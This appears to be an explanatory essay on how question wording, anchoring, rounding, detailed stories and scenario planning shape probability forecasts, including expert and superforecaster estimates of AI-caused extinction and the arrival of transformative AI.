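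Expertise does not reliably stop people from being influenced by a number they have just seen. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents tour a house and value it, using information packs that differed in the listing price. Agents shown a higher listing price gave higher valuations, although few said they had considered it. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in a written case. Those who rolled a three chose about five months on average, and those who rolled a nine chose about eight. Only a few dozen people took part, and the case was invented.

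Some anchoring results have replicated better than others. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions about facts, such as the population of Chicago, with more than 6,000 people, and found large effects on all four. Effects on prices have replicated less well. In a famous 2003 experiment, students bid much more for wine and chocolates if their social security number ended in high digits, but Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects when they tried something similar in 2012. Numbers that merely happen to be nearby, such as one in a restaurant's name, seem to have little or no effect. Anchoring is therefore most reliable when people first have to compare the number with the quantity they are estimating. The graduates in the extinction survey saw their examples right next to the question, which is more like the wheel experiment than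 the restaurant one.

None of these experiments involved AI experts making forecasts.

The number on the wheel is arbitrary, so moving towards it is a mistake. But a listing price carries information about the house, and a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened before, is also informative, so moving towards either may be right. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second by a factor of 1.4. Karger added that nobody knows yet whether such comparisons help on average.

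The lightning figure helped Rodriguez because Rodriguez knew something about how the two causes of death compare. Comparing lightning with human extinction is much harder. The examples help respondents understand what 1 in 300,000 means, but they contain no evidence about extinction, and a list of mostly rare events may lead people to assume that extinction is similarly unlikely.

Other experts' estimates are harder to classify, because they are informative only if those experts knew something. The tournament's background material on AI extinction listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median started at 6%, close to those four, and ended at 3%. The superforecasters started at 0.5% and ended at 0.38%, so the list evidently did not keep them near 5%. The list may have influenced the AI experts, or they may already have agreed with it, since many of them knew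 the literature. We can't tell which, because there was no comparison group that forecast without seeing the list. The study of economic growth has the same limitation, since Karger and his colleagues showed economists an earlier panel's averages.

### Why small probabilities suffer most

Rounding distorts very small probabilities more, in relative terms, than moderate ones. Someone who gives an event a one-in-a-million chance but has to answer in whole percentages can write 0%, which rules the event out, or 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Rounding 43% to 40% changes the estimate by less than a tenth of its value.

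A second problem is that some people write 50% when they mean "fifty-fifty, who knows?". Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin documented this habit in 1999. Imagine that ninety people give an event a 1% chance and ten have no idea and write 50%. The mean is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%,

nearly six times what anybody with an opinion believes. If the ninety had said 40%, the same ten people would have raised the mean only to 41%. The median stays at 1% in the first case and 40% in the second, which is a good reason to prefer it for rare events. Dreksler and colleagues tried to prevent the misunderstanding in their survey on subjective experience by telling respondents that 50% means "equally likely as unlikely" and that 0% means certainty that the event will never occur.

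Errors near zero also run mostly in one direction, because no one can answer below 0%. The pattern appears in a YouGov survey that asked Americans to estimate the size of groups whose true size is known (tabulated in Navarro 2025, *Some notes on probability judgement*). The median estimate was 28% for atheists, who made up 3% of the population, and 24% for bisexual people, who made up 4%. The survey asked about shares of a population rather than chances of an event, and respondents may have been thinking of their own acquaintances, but an answer of 5% for something very rare would be consistent with these results.

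Everyday words don't correspond reliably to small probabilities either. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at "maybe like 15%".

Experts give very small probabilities when the response scale allows them. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, shows AI experts' answers on the chance of extinction within five years, which range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. On a scale of whole percentages, experts would have to enter 0% or 1% for nearly all of that range. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counted seven out of 163 participants who put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Those answers barely affect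 a median. But small probabilities are often averaged with the geometric mean (multiply n forecasts and take the nth root), which is zero if any forecast is zero.

### What AI researchers said about extinction

AI researchers have given percentage answers to differently worded questions about extinction. In their 2023 survey, Grace and her colleagues gave three versions of the question to separate, randomly chosen groups of respondents.

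| What would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The difference between the first two rows is an effect of wording. Losing control of advanced AI is one of several ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment (deliberate misuse is another), so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet the group that read about loss of control gave higher answers. The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, since the means differ by about a fifth. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents become a little more worried.

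The third row describes a different event, because it covers only the next hundred years. Its answers should therefore be no higher than those in the first row, and they are not higher.

In another question in the same survey, respondents assume that HLMI exists and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, as it had been in 2016. This does not confirm the 5% in the table, because the answer here should be higher. The worst outcome includes disasters that people survive as well as extinction, and respondents are told to assume that HLMI exists. The two figures may match partly because 5% is a popular way to write "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

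The tournament's 3% isn't directly comparable either. Its questions counted only extinction, defined as fewer than about 5,000 survivors, and had a deadline of 2100. A world in which billions of people live on under the permanent control of machines would count in the survey but not in the tournament. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the tournament, shows how much such definitions can matter. The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause but a 20% chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave 1% and 9%. These gaps reflect the difference between the two events, so they aren't evidence that anyone was inconsistent.

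### Is this only a problem with tiny numbers?

In November 2025, the 1-in-X result came up in a dispute over a different survey. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected to a question that offered experts three scenarios of AI progress, and cited the extinction figures as proof that presentation can change answers drastically. Connacher Murphy, an author of the panel's report, replied that Bouchard had confused framing, which is mainly about how a question is phrased, with the separate difficulty of measuring very low probabilities. Bouchard answered that the extinction figures were one example of a broader phenomenon, and that nobody can tell how much a question biases its answers until people have answered at least two versions of it.

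Murphy is right about the size of the effect. An expert who gives a scenario 25% can at most quadruple her answer, so a factor of 750,000 is impossible in the middle of the scale. But the format can still affect answers there, since AI researchers' forecasts of HLMI differ even at probabilities well above zero depending on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. Bouchard's demand for a second version is therefore reasonable, and Murphy said that the panel would include tests of framing.

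The distinction also assumes that everyone agrees which events are improbable, but experts disagree about whether AI extinction is one of them. In a later project, the institute brought together a group that put the risk by 2100 at 25% and a group that put it at 0.1%. Someone who has thought about the subject for years and believes 25% will presumably write "1 in 4" on the other scale. A sceptic who says 0.1% because it looks like a suitably small percentage might write "1 in 100,000". If so, changing the scale would lower the sceptics' answers but not the worried experts', and the measured disagreement would grow.

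That remains a guess. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not tried the 1-in-X version on superforecasters or experts, and no such test with AI experts appears to have been published since. The effect would plausibly be weaker than among the public, because experts often already have a view and superforecasters are used to working with numbers. But even if experts were a thousand times less sensitive than the public, their answers would still shift by a factor of several hundred.

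### Better ways to ask

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, written with the institute, says people make two opposite errors with very unlikely events. They usually ignore them, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters can judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. It was also considering asking forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

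Such comparisons may help people who have no feel for small numbers. But the wheel-of-fortune experiment also began with a comparison, so researchers would have to vary the comparison event at random and check that the final answers don't simply follow it. Stan Pinsent, a reader who commented on the plans, suggested starting with the order of magnitude instead. Forecasters would first choose between 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and so on, then narrow the answer down. This needs no vivid example, but the list of ranges still has to stop somewhere, and some people may pick the last range just as they picked the lowest example.

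Some evidence suggests that the method of asking can improve accuracy. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled the information that each participant saw, so that every question had a correct answer. People's intuitions could be highly accurate, but this depended strongly on the method. They did better when they laid out a whole distribution on a graphical display than when they gave single statistics. By 2024 the institute was running its own experiment on low and middling probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov. Karger reported that some methods were giving more accurate answers for rare events, but only a few hundred people had taken part and he did not know whether the result would hold.

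Unlike lightning deaths and bee stings, AI extinction has no base rate. To narrow that gap, Karger proposes working up through questions of intermediate difficulty, such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning fifty years from now, when technology may have changed the odds. However, Philip Tetlock, who pioneered forecasting tournaments, and his colleagues write in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that it is unclear how much the techniques that produced superforecasters can improve judgements of rare, high-impact events.

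## Does a detailed story make a future seem more likely than it is?

A detailed story can make a future seem more likely than it is. People tend to judge a story by how well its parts fit together, but each added detail can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found this error among students, doctors and professional forecasters. Psychologists have argued since about how much of the error comes from faulty reasoning and how much from how researchers word their questions. The dispute matters for transformative AI because experts often present their expectations as stories, such as AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that describes AI development almost month by month.

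### How fast a chain of likely steps becomes unlikely

Every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens, so the two together can't be more probable than A alone. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A),

because the probability of B given A is never above 1. Someone who judges A and B together to be more probable than A alone commits the conjunction fallacy.

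The chance of a longer story is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. The table shows the chance of the whole story when each step has the same chance of happening, given the steps before it.

| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
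| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |

A reader may find nothing to object to in a ten-step story, but if each step has a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has only about a 35% chance of coming true.

Dates and names can lower a story's probability more than its steps do. Suppose an expert's story about a laboratory that automates its own research has five steps, each 80% likely. She thinks there is a 20% chance that 2033 is the right year and a 25% chance that the laboratory she names gets there first. The whole story then has a probability of 0.33 × 0.20 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. But thirty stories like it, with other years, laboratories and routes, could together make the same ending about as likely as not. By the conjunction rule, a story is no more probable than its ending, so the ending can be likely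 even when each story that leads to it is improbable.

### Bank tellers and doctors

Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem describes Linda, an outspoken and very bright single woman of 31. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The two psychologists asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

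Tversky and Kahneman attributed the answers to the *representativeness heuristic*, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Linda doesn't resemble a typical bank teller, but she slightly resembles a feminist one. One group ranked statements about her by probability and another by resemblance, and the average rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98). When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody obeyed the rule.

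Statistical training helped only when the relation between the two statements was easy to see. Among doctoral students in decision science who ranked eight statements about Linda, 85% ranked "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". A different group of graduate students, who had taken several statistics courses, rated only those two statements, and 36% rated "feminist bank teller" as more likely.

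Knowing the subject didn't protect people either. The researchers gave 103 hospital doctors short cases, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, but shortness of breath is typical. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors who saw both options ranked the unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

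### The forecasters in Istanbul

Details added to a story about the future usually supply a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey of men. Of these students, 58% wrongly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%. Each fact was as likely as before, but Mr G.'s age could not explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

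In April 1982 the researchers turned to forecasts for the following year. They randomly split 245 students between a bare event and the same event with a cause. One group judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other judged the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The earthquake version is much narrower, but its average estimate was higher, at 3.1% against 2.2%. (These averages, like those below, are geometric means.)

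Three months later Tversky and Kahneman repeated the design with 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other gave the probability that both this break and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen that year. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so an invasion was easy to picture. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together.

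A second pair of questions gave a smaller difference. The forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in US oil consumption at 0.22%, and of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices, so mentioning them raises the estimate less.

The two Istanbul answers about diplomacy differ by a large ratio, more than three to one, but the response scale affects how large the difference looks. Respondents chose among nine values, which included 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The two averages are less than one step apart on this scale, and higher up, a full step from 5% to 10% would only have doubled an answer. Neither event happened in 1983, so both groups would earn almost perfect Brier scores, and we can't tell from the outcome which average was more reasonable.

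A more charitable explanation is that the mention of Poland reminded the second group of a danger the first group had overlooked. If so, 0.47% may have been a sensible answer and 0.14% too low. The first group would still have made an error, but by failing to think of the most obvious route to a crisis rather than by reasoning illogically. Tversky and Kahneman's conclusion allows for this, since they wrote that people overestimate events that fit a mental picture, underestimate events that don't, or both.

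The reminder can't explain all the results in their paper. The doctors who ranked both options and the students who read both statements about Linda had the same information when judging each one, and most still broke the rule.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Imagining an outcome may make it seem more likely, even without a written story. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major postseason game, but the two groups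 did not differ in the win-loss record they predicted.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined. Their forecasts were no different from those of students who only imagined it, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on working out causes. Carroll's explanation was that people find an event easier to picture once they have pictured it, and they take that ease as a sign that the event is likely.

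Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a different mechanism. To explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it accounts for what they know. Looking at the evidence from that side makes them more confident in the outcome. On this view, any task that requires people to treat a possibility as true should have the same effect, including a conditional forecast. An expert who spends an hour working out what follows from rapid AI progress may then think rapid progress more likely, which is a reason to ask her for its probability first.

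These experiments show that imagining an outcome changes a forecast, but the change can make the forecast more accurate. Carter won the election, so the students who had imagined his victory were closer to the truth. Carroll compared people who had imagined opposite outcomes, so the gap between their forecasts could come from a shift in either group. More detail also doesn't always make a story more convincing. The cognitive scientists Tešić and Hahn count simplicity among the features that make people more likely to believe an explanation.

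### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so the same person can assign different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event.

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the theory in two formulas. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that the person sees for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

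P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The second formula concerns a description H that covers two separate possibilities, H₁ and H₂:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

"Homicide", for example, covers homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger. Spelling out both possibilities, which the theory calls *unpacking*, generally raises the support for the description even though the event is the same. Unpacking may remind people of a possibility they had forgotten or make one they already knew about more prominent.

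A medical experiment shows the size of the effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians. Each physician, at random, judged the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average answers were:

- dying during the hospital stay: 14%
- surviving the stay but dying within a year: 26%
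- living for more than one year but less than ten: 55%
- surviving for more than ten years: 69%

Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, so the averages should add up to about 100%. They added up to 164%, and each average was higher than the frequency in the medical literature.

The theory's formula can reproduce these answers. Suppose the physicians see support of 6, 13, 33 and 48 for the four outcomes, totaling 100, but give only 41% weight to whatever the question leaves unnamed. A physician who judges survival for more than ten years then compares 48 with 41% of the remaining 52, which is about 21, and answers 48 / (48 + 21), or roughly 69%. The same calculation comes within a percentage point of the other three averages. It treats the physicians as if they all held the same belief, but it shows how a group could overstate the probability of every outcome without having a strong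 view about any of them.

How much people discount the alternatives probably varies. Koehler and colleagues propose that people give less thought to the alternatives when the evidence for the named possibility is strong. They asked 115 people how likely it was that a social science student was majoring in each of four subjects, and all but seven gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The totals were higher when the student had taken statistics, which suits all four subjects, than when the student had taken modern physics. Similarly, a briefing about fast AI progress might raise an expert's probability for several incompatible scenarios at once, if researchers ask about each scenario separately.

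The excess disappears when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students about the same heart patient. Half estimated the chance that he would survive his hospital stay, and half estimated the chance that he would die during it. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Whether transformative AI arrives by 2050 also has only two possible answers, so forecasts of it should show less excess than separate forecasts of four or five detailed futures.

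Support theory also allows for the Istanbul result. Its second formula sets an upper limit on the support for a broad description but no lower limit, so a forecaster can see less support for "a break in relations" than for one vivid way the break could happen. But the theory has exceptions. In some experiments, naming examples had no effect when they were typical of the category and lowered the estimate when they were atypical. Naming an odd or far-fetched route to transformative AI might therefore make its arrival seem less likely.

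### Did people misread the question?

One objection to the conjunction fallacy is that respondents are following the rules of conversation. A person who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the first to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, in which case rating the second as more likely is not an error.

Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out in several ways. They asked 119 students to rate each statement on a scale from 1 to 9, which makes sense even if one statement includes the other, and 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When they reworded the first statement to make clear that Linda was a bank teller who might or might not be a feminist, the error rate fell to 57%, so part of the original result may well have come from the wording. In the medical study, they asked 62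 doctors whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said no. The objection has less force in Istanbul, because no forecaster saw both versions, and nothing in the question about a diplomatic break suggested that it excluded an invasion of Poland.

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig raised a different doubt, about how people read the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. If people read "bank tellers and active feminists" as covering both groups, they are right to give it a larger number than "bank tellers". In 1997 Hertwig gave students in Munich the description of Linda and asked how many of 1,000 such women fitted various phrases, with 30 students judging each phrase. They estimated 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist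 movement". Nearly a third of those who judged the phrase with "and" asked the experimenter what it meant.

Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that the error is also less common when people estimate counts instead of percentages. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Most of the students (65%) gave a higher figure for the second question. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the error. That share fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Gerd Gigerenzer took such results as evidence that many errors in probability judgement shrink or disappear when people think in frequencies.

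Later work suggests that the benefit comes from picturing a definite group of cases. When researchers varied the group and the number format separately, they could reduce errors with percentages as well as with counts. Transformative AI has no such group of cases. An interviewer can ask an expert to imagine a hundred possible futures and say in how many of them an event happens, but those futures are invented, and imagining them may not help as much as thinking about a hundred patients.

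### Comparing two people, or one person's two answers

In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky tested two versions of the Linda problem that asked for frequencies. When the same students estimated the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, most gave a number for feminist bank tellers that was no higher than their number for bank tellers. When separate groups made the two estimates, the average for feminist bank tellers was higher. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people who see both descriptions notice that one group includes the other and correct themselves, while people who see only one judge by resemblance.

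Hertwig thinks comparisons between groups can mislead. In 1999 Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large 9 is and another to rate how large 221 is. On average, 9 got the higher rating, presumably because people compared it with small numbers and compared 221 with other three-digit ones. Nobody believes that 9 is larger than 221, so two groups' answers can contradict each other even when no individual holds contradictory beliefs.

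A comparison between groups is still closer to how people read AI forecasts, because someone who reads a detailed scenario rarely sees the same outcome stated without the details. Tversky and Kahneman made the same point about doctors, judges and political analysts, who usually consider one event at a time, so nothing prompts them to look for contradictions.

Hertwig and Kahneman ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, instead of continuing to write replies to each other. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) asked students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Separate groups judged the different phrases. Hertwig predicted that the phrase "and are", which is hard to misread, would remove the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not.

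In the first experiment, each student also judged one unrelated category, high school teachers. In the second, which Hertwig proposed, students judged the critical phrase alone. In the third, which Kahneman proposed, they first ranked it among five other categories. The table gives the average estimates.

| Phrase | With one other category | Alone | With five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
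| Bank tellers *and* feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers *and are* feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Neither Hertwig's nor Kahneman's theory had predicted this pattern. When other categories were present, both phrases produced the effect, which counts against Hertwig's explanation. When students judged "and are" alone, it produced no effect, which Kahneman called a complete surprise. A second character, a rebellious college dropout named James, showed no effect in the first experiment but did in the third.

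They agreed that seeing other categories leads people to compare, and that comparison encourages the error, but disagreed about why. Kahneman thought people analyse the words of a single phrase but rely on a mental picture when comparing. Hertwig pointed to which estimates had changed. Between the second and third experiments, the estimate for "bank tellers" fell by a third while the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" hardly changed, so at least in that comparison, the plain description became less convincing rather than the detailed one more convincing.

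A larger replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, supported Kahneman on the wording. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance and tested 1,032 people. They found the effect for Linda and no sign that the ambiguity of "and" explained it, but they found no effect for James.

The error is real, but whether respondents make it depends on how well the added detail fits, what else they are judging, and whether they can see that one description contains the other. A survey that presents several AI scenarios side by side invites comparison, as the first and third experiments did, so its organisers have more reason to worry about it than those who ask about one clearly worded outcome.

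### What stories do better than bare questions

People can overlook possibilities that a more detailed question would bring to mind. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above", which they gave 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Both figures cover the same possibilities, but the shorter list had led doctors to neglect some of them.

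Such reminders can also change decisions. In another of the team's cases, a patient had a fever and a headache. 20% of medical students recommended a brain scan when the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four other diagnoses, some of them serious. A story about AI can likewise draw attention to a danger that a government would otherwise not prepare for.

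Stories also show how one event would lead to another. An expert who says "35% by 2040" gives others little to argue with. If she describes which tasks AI automates first, how that affects the speed of research and how companies respond, critics can dispute a particular step, and she can check whether the early steps happen.

Conviction narrative theory gives stories a larger role in decisions. The psychoanalyst David Tuckett, who interviewed fund managers about how they invest, developed it with colleagues including the psychologist Samuel Johnson. It covers decisions under *radical uncertainty*, where people can't list all the possible outcomes or give them meaningful probabilities. According to the theory, people look for a narrative that feels right as an explanation of what they know. They use it to imagine what could happen next, and act according to how they feel about that future.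 A good narrative gives them enough conviction to act even though they can't calculate the best choice.

Transformative AI fits this description of radical uncertainty fairly well. But the theory mainly explains how people manage to decide, and doesn't show that their narratives come true. A fund manager can feel complete conviction and still lose money. The coherence that helps people commit to a plan also made the invasion of Poland and the diplomatic break together seem more probable than the break alone. Stories are therefore better suited to planning than to estimating probabilities.

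Tversky and Kahneman made much the same distinction. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on probabilities, but that they could be very misleading as the main way of estimating probabilities.

Suppose an expert gives transformative AI by 2035 a 2% chance, then reads a story in which it arrives in 2034 and gives that story a 5% chance. Her answers contradict each other, because the outcome must be at least as probable as any single route to it. She can raise the 2% if she had overlooked a route, or lower the 5% if the story made its events seem more likely than they are. The contradiction alone doesn't show which answer is wrong.

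### How to test this with AI experts

None of these experiments tested AI experts on forecasts of AI, and the Istanbul forecasters come closest. The effect might be smaller among AI experts because many of them already know the common stories about AI, so reading one again would bring little new to mind. It could also be larger, since they may have spent years imagining and explaining particular outcomes, which on Koehler's account would have raised their confidence in those outcomes long before any survey.

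A good test would need one more group than the Istanbul study had. Researchers could randomly assign experts to three versions of a question about transformative AI by 2035:

1. the probability that it arrives by then, with no story
2. the probability that a laboratory automates its own research by 2032 *and* transformative AI arrives by 2035
3. the probability that it arrives by 2035 by any route, after a reminder that a laboratory might automate its own research by 2032

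The second and third groups would have the same information, so a reminder about automated research couldn't explain a difference between them. If the second group gave higher probabilities on average than the third, the cause would have to be the conjunction error. If the third group gave higher probabilities than the first, the story would have changed the experts' view of the outcome. Either experts overlooked a route to the outcome when they saw only the bare question, or the story led them to overestimate that route. To find out which, researchers would have to repeat the test with AI events that resolve within months and compare the answers with what happened.

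## Does scenario planning improve judgement?

Scenario planning can improve decisions, but it can also make forecasts worse. Transport experts chose more flexible investments after working through several futures. But business students forecast sales less accurately after reading scenarios, and political experts gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to 158%.

Scenario planners try to avoid being swayed by a single detailed story by writing several that contradict each other.

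### How the method works

Government agencies in the United States and France began planning with scenarios in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted the method in the late 1960s, and other firms noticed when Shell coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) states that by 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, reported using scenarios.

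Suppose a ministry wants to plan how to retrain workers over the next fifteen years. Its planners start by listing the driving forces, which are the trends and events that could change the labour market: an ageing population, cheaper computing, more capable AI and the speed at which firms adopt it. Some of these are fairly predictable. The population will age in any case, so ageing goes into every scenario. The planners then look for the critical uncertainties, the forces that matter a lot and could go either way. They might choose the capability of AI and the speed of adoption. Crossing the two gives four scenarios:

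| | Firms adopt AI slowly | Firms adopt AI quickly |
|---|---|---|
| AI handles only routine office tasks | Little changes | Clerical jobs shrink |
| AI handles most office tasks | Skills go unused for years | Most office work changes at once |

The planners turn each box into a story with causes, dates and people, then test their options against all four. A college that trains paralegals would be useful in some of these futures and a waste in others, but grants that workers can spend on any course would be of some use in all of them. Planners call an option like the grants *robust*.

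Companies have based large decisions on scenario planning. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* gives the example of the delivery company UPS, whose managers considered four scenarios. One of them, "Brave New World", described a deregulated, globalised market and convinced them to invest in retail locations. But we can't tell from this one example what the managers would have done without the scenario.

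### Why many practitioners leave out probabilities

Many practitioners refuse to say how likely their scenarios are. One reason is that even four detailed stories leave out nearly everything that could happen, so their probabilities would add up to far less than 100%. This objection doesn't apply to broad categories, such as the slow, moderate and rapid AI progress in the study by Karger and colleagues.

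Practitioners also worry that if one scenario is labelled 60% likely, managers may plan for that one and forget the rest, which is the habit the exercise is supposed to break. Some planners avoid writing a "middle" scenario for the same reason.

The deeper objection to assigning probabilities is that nobody has a sound basis for them. Past frequencies are a poor guide to a future that differs from the past, and on this view it is better to admit that we don't know than to invent a figure such as 30%.

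But leaving out probabilities doesn't always remove the need for them. Suppose a company can build a factory that earns $100 million if AI progress is rapid and loses $40 million if it isn't. If p is the probability of rapid progress, building makes money on average only if

100p − 40(1 − p) > 0,

so p has to be above 40/140, or about 29%. Managers who care about average profit and decide to build are betting that p is higher than that, whether or not anybody wrote it down. If they could lease a smaller factory that earns $10 million in either case, they could be sure of a profit without estimating p at all. To know whether building is better than leasing, though, they would still have to judge whether p is above 36%. Planners can do without probabilities when they find an option that does well everywhere at little cost. When the robust option is expensive or mediocre, they need at least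 a rough idea.

### Do several futures make people less sure?

People usually give ranges that are too narrow, and advocates of scenario planning hope that picturing several futures will widen them. *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reported some support for this. Master's students in business gave forecasts and ranges for quantities relevant to strategic issues they had chosen, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and widened their ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker explained this as one bias countering another, because the details that make a story too convincing also make people take seriously a future they would otherwise have ignored. But the study had no comparison group, so thinking about the questions a second time might have widened the ranges even without scenarios.

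Three years later, a study with a comparison group seemed to find the opposite. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 psychology students one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them to forecast quantities such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and two conflicting scenarios didn't make them less confident than one.

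The two results are compatible, because a confidence rating and a range measure different things. Someone who has read two pages about population growth may feel better informed and also realise that the figure could be much higher or lower than she had thought. Kuhn and Sniezek therefore measured confidence and subjective uncertainty separately. Confidence rose after students read any scenario, but uncertainty also depended on the number and type of scenarios. The students in the two studies also differed in how well they knew their subject, since Schoemaker's students had picked issues familiar to them.

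Later experiments also mostly found that scenarios raise confidence. Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013), in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, found this among people who forecast from charts of past data and gave their forecasts as ranges. A second scenario can strengthen the effect of the first. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made forecasts for a given scenario, and some had also seen a scenario describing the opposite future. Those who had seen both were more confident in their forecasts, which were also more extreme in the direction of the scenario they were judging, even though the opposite scenario should not have changed what that scenario meant.

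That is awkward for scenario planning, which relies mainly on contrast between scenarios. The contrast may be harmless when planners only want to know whether a plan would survive an extreme future, but it probably exaggerates their estimates of how much demand or growth to expect in that future.

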